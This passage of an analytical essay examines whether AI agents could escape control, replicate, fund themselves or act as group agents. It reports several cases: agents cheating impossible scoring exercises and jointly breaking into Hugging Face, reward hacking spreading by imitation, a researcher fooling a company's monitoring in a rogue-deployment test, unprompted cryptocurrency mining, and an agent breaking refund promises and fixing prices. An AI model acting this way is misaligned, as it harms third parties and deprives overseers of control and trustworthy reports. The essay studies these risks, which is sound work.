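The result is evidence against the motive the stories give AI. An AI like Sable, which wants to be free of its makers so it can pursue a long-term goal, has no reason to stay contained just because someone has explained the rules. It might stay contained if it suspected a test, so good behaviour in an experiment can't rule out an AI that is hiding its aims and waiting. But reaching outside to finish a routine task looks more like taking an unauthorised shortcut than trying to escape.

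One report from early 2026 seems to fit the power-seeking argument better. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba said that an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and that the team's servers showed signs of cryptocurrency mining, although no prompt had asked for either. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) retells the story. If it is accurate, an agent took computing power for a purpose its makers hadn't given it, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some readers doubted the account, partly because the passage about the incident, unlike most of the paper, read as if an AI had written it. Even by the team's account, the mining ran on the developer's servers and set off security alarms, and the team didn't report that the agent spent the money on itself.

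### Can a model copy itself?

A full escape requires several skills, and an AI that lacks any one of them will probably fail. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks escape into four abilities. The researchers started from the outcome of an AI copying itself across the internet and worked backwards through everything it would need until they reached tasks small enough to test. This produced 65 tasks in 20 families.

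| Ability | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights | Copy weights from a protected server | Models struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider | Models handled providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, but failed identity checks |
| Replicating onto new computers | Set up a copy that can set up another copy | Models struggled |
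| Persisting there | Keep control of a network of machines | Models struggled to build anything lasting from scratch |

The institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest version of each task. These figures make the models sound more reliable than they were, because the score counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of doing so, if the attempts are independent:

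1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

In a test, nine failures cost nothing. For an AI that is trying to steal its own weights, one failure might bring an investigation.

The scores could also be too low. Some models claimed to have finished without doing anything, skipped steps that seemed unethical, or noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue, even though they might have been able to do the tasks.

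All these results are now out of date. The institute expected better image generators to help models pass the identity check, which required a convincing selfie and a matching fake document. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on replication tests above 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. Models have improved a great deal since that report.

RepliBench was more useful as reassurance when scores were low, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't carry out a real attempt. High scores don't show that a model could succeed, since a real attempt means doing everything in sequence, in secret, against people who respond. The researchers also gave the models a lot of help by telling them what to do, simulating many of the outside services, and starting each task from a clean position even if the model would never have got that far by itself.

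Tegmark's Omega Team and Segerie's $1-an-hour test both treat money as what an AI needs to grow. In RepliBench, renting a computer was among the easier tasks, but keeping a copy running on it was among the harder ones. A story in which an AI with plenty of money simply "spreads" therefore leaves out much of the work.

The institute also suggested that models might be kept from replicating mainly by a lack of ability rather than motive. Its evidence for the motive came from experiments in which, under particular conditions, models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights. Newer evidence from inside the leading companies casts doubt on this.

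### Rogue deployments inside the developer

An AI can get out of control without leaving its developer's computers. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" for cases in which an AI runs without the safeguards and oversight that are supposed to apply to it, whether on the developer's computers or elsewhere using stolen weights.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the second possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to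 start a rogue deployment.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it last. According to the report, they couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

Agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as it was easy to check whether the work was going well. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. This makes sense because an agent can test its code, but it may get no feedback on how well it is hiding until somebody finds it.

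METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task, or to appear to have completed it. By early 2026, models had become far more capable than the ones RepliBench first tested, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. So a lack of motive was probably holding them back, along with a lack of skill. That might change, because an agent that takes extra computing power to finish today's task has already done the risky part, and a longer task would give it a reason to keep what it took.

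To test whether an AI would have the opportunity to go rogue, METR had a researcher work inside Anthropic for three weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the researcher had to imagine being an evil Claude and find a way to launch a rogue deployment unnoticed. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software. But a human attacker can plan in private, while the best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and the company could read it. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

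A rogue deployment inside a company does not need to fund itself. The developer pays for the chips and electricity, and a few dozen extra agents could go unnoticed in the bill. Whether an AI can earn more than it costs to run matters a great deal for a rogue on rented servers, but a deployment inside a company survives or fails depending on how quickly people find the agents and shut them down. This situation is much closer to Bostrom's single agent facing its makers than to a market, although other developers and outside evaluators can still influence how hard anyone looks.

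METR disclosed several limits to its judgement. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and companies could redact private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The assessment covers about four weeks, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the reassuring half of its conclusion should not be taken to describe the end of 2026.

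### Can an AI run a business?

The best-known attempt to have an AI earn money legitimately is Anthropic's Project Vend. In 2025 the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

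Later in 2025 Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk it into bad deals. Because the model and the procedures changed together, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a smarter AI, which matters here because an escaped AI would have to provide its own procedures.

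Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, against about $840 for a person who tried it once. But in one of its runs, the model treated the business as closed and, when the $2 charges continued, tried to report them to the FBI as a crime. Every model had some runs that failed in a similar way, often after it got a delivery date wrong.

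An investor who owns a hundred vending machines may be able to tolerate an erratic manager, because profits from some machines cover losses from others. A lone fugitive AI has only one budget and could go bankrupt in its first bad week. The stories avoid this problem by making the AI nearly infallible. A more realistic story would have many copies of the AI, most of which fail.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made far more money in a later version of the simulation, partly by promising refunds it never paid and by fixing prices with competitors when it had them. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The price-fixing matters to the argument that competition would hold down a rogue AI's earnings, because rivals push prices down only if they compete, and here the AI found it more profitable to collude. A real cartel would be harder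 to maintain, because anyone with a similar model could open another vending machine nearby.

None of these businesses shows that an AI can support itself. People provided the starting money, the legal identity, the premises and, in the simulation, the whole economy. A shop's profit would also have to cover the cost of running the model.

### AIs with cryptocurrency wallets

An AI that can't pass a bank's identity check can still use cryptocurrency, which is why Clippy and Sable both steal it and why Bayern's ownerless company runs on Bitcoin. Many developers of AI agents see the inability to hold money as a serious handicap. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe efforts to remove this handicap and argue that doing so could create new kinds of harm. (A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that makes payments automatically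 when its conditions are met.) They call for more technical research on preventing those harms.

By 2026, many crypto projects advertised AI agents. Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of universities that includes Cornell Tech, surveyed more than 1,900 projects to check whether the agents were real. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that most of the platforms showed no clear evidence of an AI making trades by itself. The projects' tokens, which people buy hoping they will rise in value, were together worth over $3 billion. Token holders collectively lost $191.7 million, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains.

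Without a record of autonomous trading, the value of these tokens is no evidence of what AI agents can earn, although an AI may have been trading. People can bid up a token's price because an AI supposedly manages it, even if the AI earns nothing. A rogue AI could in principle make money the same way, by persuading people to invest in it. RepliBench found that models had some success at persuading simulated people to hand over money. But the AI would depend on finding more people willing to invest, and it would compete for them with the small number of experienced people who took most of the gains in these markets.

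IC3's June 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, is also sceptical about independence. According to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, the researchers concluded that crypto tools can help with parts of an AI system but don't by themselves supply trust, intelligence or independent control. In the University of Bern (2026) announcement, Juels, one of the survey's editors, compared naively combining crypto and AI to "soldering Jell-O".

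A wallet alone isn't enough, because whoever runs the computer can usually switch the agent off, change its instructions or read the key that unlocks its money. Bayern's scheme removes the owner of the business, but somebody still owns the server. A wallet makes it possible for an AI to keep what it earns, which is one premise of the self-funding stories, but it doesn't make earning money or hiding any easier.

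### Copying a persona instead of a model

An AI can spread without taking its weights with it, although the escape stories assume it must. Many agents in 2026 consist of a rented model plus a persona, which is text that gives the agent a name, a personality, a goal, and notes about what it has done so far. Anyone with an account at an AI company can send this text to a model, and the model will take up the role. A persona is easier to copy than the weights of a leading model, which are enormous and closely guarded, because it fits in a small file that an agent can copy by itself.

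A persona could therefore spread without stealing anything from a developer. An agent could persuade its owner's friends to run copies of it, or earn enough to open more accounts. If one AI company blocked it, it could move to another company's model. It might behave a little differently there, but it would have the same memories and the same written goal.

This kind of replicator is easier to start and easier to stop than a stolen model. It has to send its text to an AI company every time it needs a response from a model, and only a few companies offer models good enough for long, complicated projects. Those companies can search for the text once they know what to look for. Some models will also refuse to take on the role because of their training. A thief with a copy of the weights could try to train the refusals away.

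Open-weight models weaken these controls, since a persona that runs on one doesn't need permission from the model's developer. But the best open-weight models still require expensive hardware and some expertise, and a rogue AI operating alone couldn't spread that expense over thousands of customers as a commercial provider can. A smaller model would be cheaper but worse at staying hidden and earning money. As open-weight models improve, the two kinds of replication could merge, with an AI copying both its persona and a downloaded model to any computer that can run them.

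Personas can also change as they spread, because agents edit their own notes and people edit their agents. As with Segerie's rogue AIs, the versions that spread best would become the most common, whatever their original authors wanted, so harmful goals could arise without a flaw in any company's training. But the ability to mutate doesn't make a replicator successful, and most lineages in nature have died out. A persona's success depends largely on whether the average altered copy works as well as its parent, which nobody seems to have measured.

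When large numbers of personal agents appeared online in early 2026, some observers thought they might spiral out of control within weeks or months. They didn't, apparently because they weren't autonomous enough to keep going without people.

Personas pose the opposite problem for counting AIs from the 10,000 instances, which had the same weights but different tasks. Copies of one persona could run on five companies' models, each with its own weights, and all work towards the same written goal.

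## When many copies act as one agent

Copies of one persona that run on five companies' models share a written goal, but that isn't enough to make them one agent. Thousands of fans want the same football team to win, and they aren't one agent because they have no way to decide together what to do about it. The club does have a way to decide, so it can give a five-year contract to a player whom half the board dislikes, and it still owes the wages after every director who agreed to the contract has left. Philosophers call a collective like this a group agent, meaning that the collective itself has aims and acts on them.

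List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares group agents with AI systems, since both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect the social world. A large team of AI instances could fit both categories, because it consists of AI systems and might be organised like a firm.

### How a group makes up its mind

A group agent needs judgments as well as aims, and its judgments are surprisingly hard to build from those of its members. Suppose the three directors of a ferry company agree to buy a second ferry if and only if demand will grow and the company can afford the loan. They vote on each question.

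| Director | Will demand grow? | Can we afford the loan? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the board's are inconsistent because it holds that the company meets both conditions for buying the ferry and still refuses to buy it.

List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that when questions are linked in this way, no method, majority voting or otherwise, can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from the members, give each member equal weight, settle every question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

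The board can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It might vote on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, but then it buys a ferry that two of its three directors voted against. It might vote only on the purchase, but then it has no agreed reason to give the bank. Or it could let Amir decide everything. A board that votes on the conditions can end up with a view that most of its members reject. That is a good reason to treat the board as an agent in its own right, because you couldn't predict what it will do by asking each director whether to buy.

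Disagreement causes the problem. If each of three members picked "yes" or "no" on the two conditions at random, the majority would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. For a very large committee, the figure approaches 25%. This contradiction doesn't arise when members always give the same answers, so copies of one model may be able to act as a unit with much cruder procedures than people need. However, voting, like averaging, can't remove the errors that all the copies share.

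### Similar and varied populations

How much copies agree depends on how alike they are, and the AIs in the world as a whole can also be more or less alike. Their population is homogeneous if nearly all the AIs in use are copies or close relatives of one another, and heterogeneous if developers have trained them in very different ways. How alike the AIs are is a separate question from how many actors hold power and how fast AI improves. For example, fifty governments could slowly build up their own AI workforces and still end up with much the same system if they all licensed it from one company or followed the same training method.

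There are good economic reasons to expect AI systems to be similar. Training a model costs far more than running a copy, so most organisations will rent or adapt an existing one. A state that insists on its own model will probably use a method that has already worked, because failed training runs are expensive. Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones, so new models may share the strengths and faults of the old.

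If AIs are alike in their goals too, either nearly all of them are safe or nearly none are. This would undermine the hope that, in a world of many AIs, the safe ones would keep a rogue one in check. There might also be less warning. A badly aligned AI that expects an AI with different goals to replace it has a reason to act early, when it will probably fail and people will notice. If it expects a successor with the same goals, it can wait.

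The step from similar design to similar goals is weak. Companies train the same base model on different data for different jobs, which might change each version's goals. Some researchers reply that this extra training mainly teaches a general system which job to do, without changing any deeper goals. That may be true when the adjustment is light but not after months of further training. Similarity also wouldn't remove every warning, because a deceptive AI can be bad at deception.

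Copies of a model can fail together without communicating if they all misread the same sentence in the same way. Cooperation requires more than similarity, since humans are very similar and still fight over who gets what. Instances of one model can also have opposed goals if their preferences are indexical, meaning that they refer to "me" or "mine", as when each instance wants its own customer to win.

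Similarity might help copies cooperate even when each cares only about its own task. Suppose an instance that shares a discovery loses 1 point and the other instance gains 3. An instance that treats the other's choice as fixed will not share. But if two instances reason identically from the same position, they will make the same choice, so either both share and gain 2 points each, or neither shares and both gain nothing. This gives each a reason to share, but the reason gets weaker once the instances have different tasks, budgets and histories, as instances at work usually do.

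### The organisation behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found each other by accident and organised an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work and reasoning.

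OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40% were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Agents stuck on these started looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them found a way to leave messages in a software store that the others also used, and it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this makeshift message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of a single unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

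The agents worked together to fool the program that would score their exercises. Within hours, they figured out how to calculate the correct answers. But a research paper about the exercises led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instances of the same model drew the same wrong conclusion from the same paper, and hundreds of them then spent days trying to get past a check that apparently didn't exist.

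The agent that started the board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, an agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget arrived, and the founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over. The new agent delegated by sending hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents ran the attack on Hugging Face itself.

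The agents also developed rules. A piece of shared work could have an owner, and anyone could call for a hold or veto a plan. When one owner went silent, a teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then did the owner's job. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent wanted to email a real researcher for access to data and asked the board for consent. A peer vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a person, and the agent dropped the idea.

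At other times they organised themselves badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky plan and went ahead when none came. Another had called for a hold but found that somebody had overwritten its work anyway. The coordinator complained that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and nobody ever wrote to the earlier one. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, though at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

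A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Such refusals were rare, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They warn that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

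### One agent, a group agent, or one incentive?

One could describe the 1,200 instances as a single agent running in many places. They shared discoveries freely and didn't seem to free-ride on each other's work. Some even ruined their own chances of success to learn something for the others. For example, several volunteers tried to crash the program they had to break into so they could see whether a doctored version would replace it. If none did, the volunteer had almost certainly failed its own exercise.

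Duplicated work and crossed messages are compatible with this description, because a single agent with slow connections between its parts would have the same problems. The bargaining is harder to reconcile with it. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own run was worthless anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have gone through with it, citing fairness among its reasons. If the two had shared a goal, they could have settled the question on the facts, without appealing to promises or fairness.

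The volunteers' sacrifices were also smaller than they look. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its exercise, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others gain 3 expected passes and the agent loses 0.02. It will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. If it had a 60% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass at more than a fifth of its own. An agent that made no distinction between its own task and anyone else's would volunteer in both cases.

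Recruiters mostly approached agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so a very weak concern for others could explain most of the volunteering. One agent with a very large budget left also agreed to sacrifice its run, but only after persuasion, and it reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first thought of planting devices to spy on the scorer removed its own shortly before finishing, because a malfunction might have made it fail.

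The board was closer to a group agent. It had a project that no member could have finished alone, and Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability couldn't have got as far. Its members divided the work and sometimes obeyed vetoes when they would have preferred to go ahead. The board also survived changes in membership. The founder handed over to a successor, and after 13 July a later batch of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

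The board had no way to commit its members as a whole. Nobody decided that it should attack Hugging Face. An agent posted a break-in method that worked, others confirmed it, and hundreds dropped what they were doing, much as people do in a gold rush. Some of the smaller teams have a better claim to being group agents. The team that managed the doctored programs had owners, precedents and a procedure for objections, and its members mostly followed them. It seems reasonable to call that team a group agent, if only for a few hours.

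The simplest description is many agents with the same incentive. Each agent given an impossible exercise needed a general way to cheat, and a method that one found would work for all. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the investigators had each agent's reasoning sorted by motive, with more than one motive allowed. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a motive for 97 agents, and getting solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89. Direct assignments were a motive for 25, and helping peers or strengthening the group for 21. Nobody checked this sorting carefully, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large.

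A shared incentive explains why so many agents joined, but not why some planted spying devices that would report back only after their own runs had ended. They may have done so partly out of obedience. One of OpenAI's researchers noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and one volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective". The agents are probably best described as many individuals with the same incentive and some willingness to help one another, who built a few functioning group agents.

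These descriptions call for different remedies. Losing a coordinator would have little effect on a single agent spread over 1,200 instances, because any other instance could take its place. A group agent depends on its leaders, rules and means of communication, so removing those would disable it. If the cause is a common incentive, a developer can remove the impossible exercises or tell the agents how the scorer works. The end of the attack doesn't settle which remedy would have worked. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. But the board also lost a large share of its ordinary members, and by then the break-in had produced little that was useful against the scorer.

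### Do instances care about each other's tasks?

In *Help peer*, Goedecke takes the attack as evidence that instances don't regard each other's tasks as their own. The title comes from the reasoning of one of the agents, which noted that helping another agent wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a general method if somebody freed up the time. Goedecke reads this as indirect self-interest, because the agent looked for a way that helping would eventually benefit its own task, and it wouldn't have needed one if it had already cared about the other agent's task.

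Whether copies act as one agent matters to people who hope AI will end the conflicts that stop humans cooperating. Even very intelligent agents can end up in arms races if they have separate interests. Goedecke thinks only two kinds of AI would avoid this: a single AI far more powerful than the rest, or copies that see themselves as one being and can't imagine having conflicting goals. Neither looks likely on present trends. Hardware that can train a model can also run thousands of copies of it, so any strong model will have many instances. Developers train models to do well in individual conversations, as members of what Anthropic's chief executive has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and hardly at all as parts of one mind. When models work together, one usually gives orders to the others.

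Goedecke is right that the agents thought of one another as separate. Several described their help as altruistic, and you can only be altruistic towards somebody else. But the claim that they helped only when it benefited them is too strong. Agents sometimes ran experiments whose results they would never see, and one shared a discovery because it thought withholding it might be unfair.

A shared identity would also create a weakness, because an instance that trusts every copy of itself as it trusts its own memory would believe an impostor just as readily. The agents on the board therefore had good reason to start signing their messages.

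### How cheating spreads without a plan

Agents can also start to behave alike by copying each other, without a shared goal or agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to return the wrong answer the test required.

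In most experiments, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. What they saw there had a very large effect on the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
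| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both could be true. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. The record also shows them a method for passing a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats. Permission alone can start the cheating. Of 68 single agents that had no teammates' work to look at but read one sentence saying that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests, 30 cheated.

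Sympathy between copies doesn't seem to be why agents copy each other's cheats. In one comparison, agents saw the same accepted cheat presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. If agents followed other instances because they identified with them, their own past work should have had at least as much influence.

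Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing what the system had accepted, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. In the networks where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

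Smaller tests gave a similar result. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The cheating therefore spread mostly because each agent was reacting to the text in front of it. An observer who saw a whole team cheating in the same way might infer a common aim, even though most of the pattern would disappear in a new conversation.

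This helps explain why agents rushed to join the attack on Hugging Face. One of them admitted that the break-in was outside its instructions but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents on the board had no system for marking a cheat as accepted, but they could see that their peers had found something that worked.

Copies that imitate each other can also imitate caution if an agent warns the others early enough. When an unlabeled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When one honest agent had posted a warning about the faulty test, 12 cheated, and when there were two warnings, 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

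A varied population may therefore be safer than a uniform one, since some members might give the warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not resist imitation as well. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the experimenter planted the first cheat.

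### Debate inside one model

Even a single instance may contain something like a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models produce while working on a problem. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including the ones built on the same foundations. Another AI then looked for signs of conversation in the text, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, open disagreement and attempts to reconcile opposing views.

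The reasoning models' text read much more like a discussion. After allowing for its greater length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than its ordinary counterpart's, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. On one chemistry problem it kept objecting to its own suggestions, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer. Such behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

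Kim and colleagues then tested whether the discussion helps. They trained small models and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format, and the models' outputs began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. Strengthening an internal feature associated with conversational surprise also made one model's answers more accurate. The researchers call the result a "society of thought".

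A model arguing with itself in four voices is more like one careful person weighing considerations than like four agents. The voices share the single goal of getting the answer right, and none of them can act alone or keep anything back for later. The model also has an advantage over the ferry company's board. If it decides that the company meets both conditions but also decides not to buy, it can notice the conflict a few lines later and revise any of those judgments, because they are all in its text.

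In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly that intelligence has always been social, and that the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike ability is almost certainly wrong. Two of the three also worked on the study of reasoning models. According to the paper, language, writing and bureaucracy each formed many people into a new and larger thinking unit, and AI continues the series. For example, a scribe who kept grain accounts in ancient Sumer didn't need to understand the economy that the accounts helped to run.

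This view may well be right about where ability comes from, but we can infer little from it about how many goals or power-holders there will be. If one government commands a million machines, there is still only one power-holder. The same is true if a million voices inside an AI system only debate how to carry out one company's wishes.

Evans and colleagues also point out that the number of agents needn't stay fixed. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, divide the work among them and combine the results, and any copy can do the same. Suppose an agent splits into five to plan a factory and becomes one again an hour later. During that hour, it would be fair to call the five copies one agent if each would give up its part of the plan as soon as the overall plan needed something different. OpenAI's agents didn't always meet that condition. Each had its own exercise to pass,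 and some hesitated, bargained or backed out when the group asked them to give it up.

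## General capability from services, markets and teams

Each of the five copies that plan the factory could probably have planned it alone, given enough time. But a group can also have general ability that none of its members has. The people of a city can build a hospital, although none of them knows how to do all the work. If advanced AI takes this form, the single-agent model starts from a false assumption, which is that general ability is located in one system.

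### AI as a set of services

Drexler (2019) developed a model of this kind, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. In this model, AI services perform more and more tasks, with increasing skill, until together they can do nearly everything.

Drexler's standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has returned the text in another language. To translate a physics paper well, the system may need to know more physics than any human translator does, but it doesn't need money, allies or plans beyond the job, and stopping to gather resources would only slow it down. Drexler points out that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this, because an enormously intelligent system can have a small goal that ends when the job does.

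AI research is also a collection of tasks, such as designing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and testing products. If AI can gradually take over all human work, it can take over these tasks too, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.

AI can therefore improve AI without any system modifying itself. One system can find a better training method and another can use it to build a new translator, without either system changing. Similarly, a machine-tool factory improves by making better machine tools, not by having a lathe rebuild itself. Drexler argues that this is easier than packing all the skills of a research laboratory into one agent. He sees no obvious limit to how fast it could go, so CAIS is not a forecast of slow progress.

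When a client wants something that no existing service can do, other services can interpret the request, suggest designs, and build and test a new system. Drexler counts this open-ended ability to develop new abilities as general intelligence, and it belongs to the collection of services as a whole.

Agents are one of the products that AI services could build. A client may order a self-driving car, or even a general-purpose agent that keeps rewriting itself. But anyone who could build such a general-purpose agent could more easily build services that do the same work, so Drexler expects little incentive to build one. If somebody built one anyway, the rest of the world would already have very capable security services to contain it.

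After GPT-4 came out, Drexler stressed that his AI services model supplements concerns about agents rather than replacing them. Dangerous agents could still appear, perhaps unavoidably. In his 2019 report, he also expected human organisations to seek resources and power even if the services they use do not.

### How the forecast has fared

One objection to CAIS is that general learners may beat specialists. Knowing physics helps a translator with physics papers, and reading papers in many languages may help a system learn physics. If skills overlap like this, a system that learns all of them could be better at each than a system that learns only one. Training one general system also spreads the cost of training over many uses.

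The same general models now translate, write code and search the web. Companies still adapt them to particular jobs, but usually start from a model that can already do most of the others. Drexler had pictured specialised systems, and later acknowledged that general agents looked easier to build than he had assumed in his report.

The other main objection is that people can assemble services into agents, as in the hospital's purchasing system. Branwen's argument about speed explains why a firm would want to. Drexler replies that competition pushes people to hand over quick tactical decisions but not strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and a person can evaluate the machine's advice. His reply seems right for a merger or a declaration of war, but it is less convincing for the thousands of medium-sized decisions in a long software project, which companies now leave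 to agents with little supervision.

Drexler's forecast was largely right about how AI would improve. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where it works alongside staff on many separate parts of the job. Companies also keep development and use apart, as he expected. They train a new version and then replace the old one with it.

Drexler's report was less accurate about what people would want to buy. Customers plainly want general agents, and the report gave little indication of how quickly these would become the industry's main product. Strictly speaking, though, Drexler's doubts were about agents that rewrite themselves, which today's agents don't do.

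The hope that bounded tasks would keep AI safe has fared worst, because a task with a clear end can still leave the choice of means unrestricted. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face each had one such exercise, and they joined the attack because they thought it would help them finish.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of buying AI. It argues that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs.

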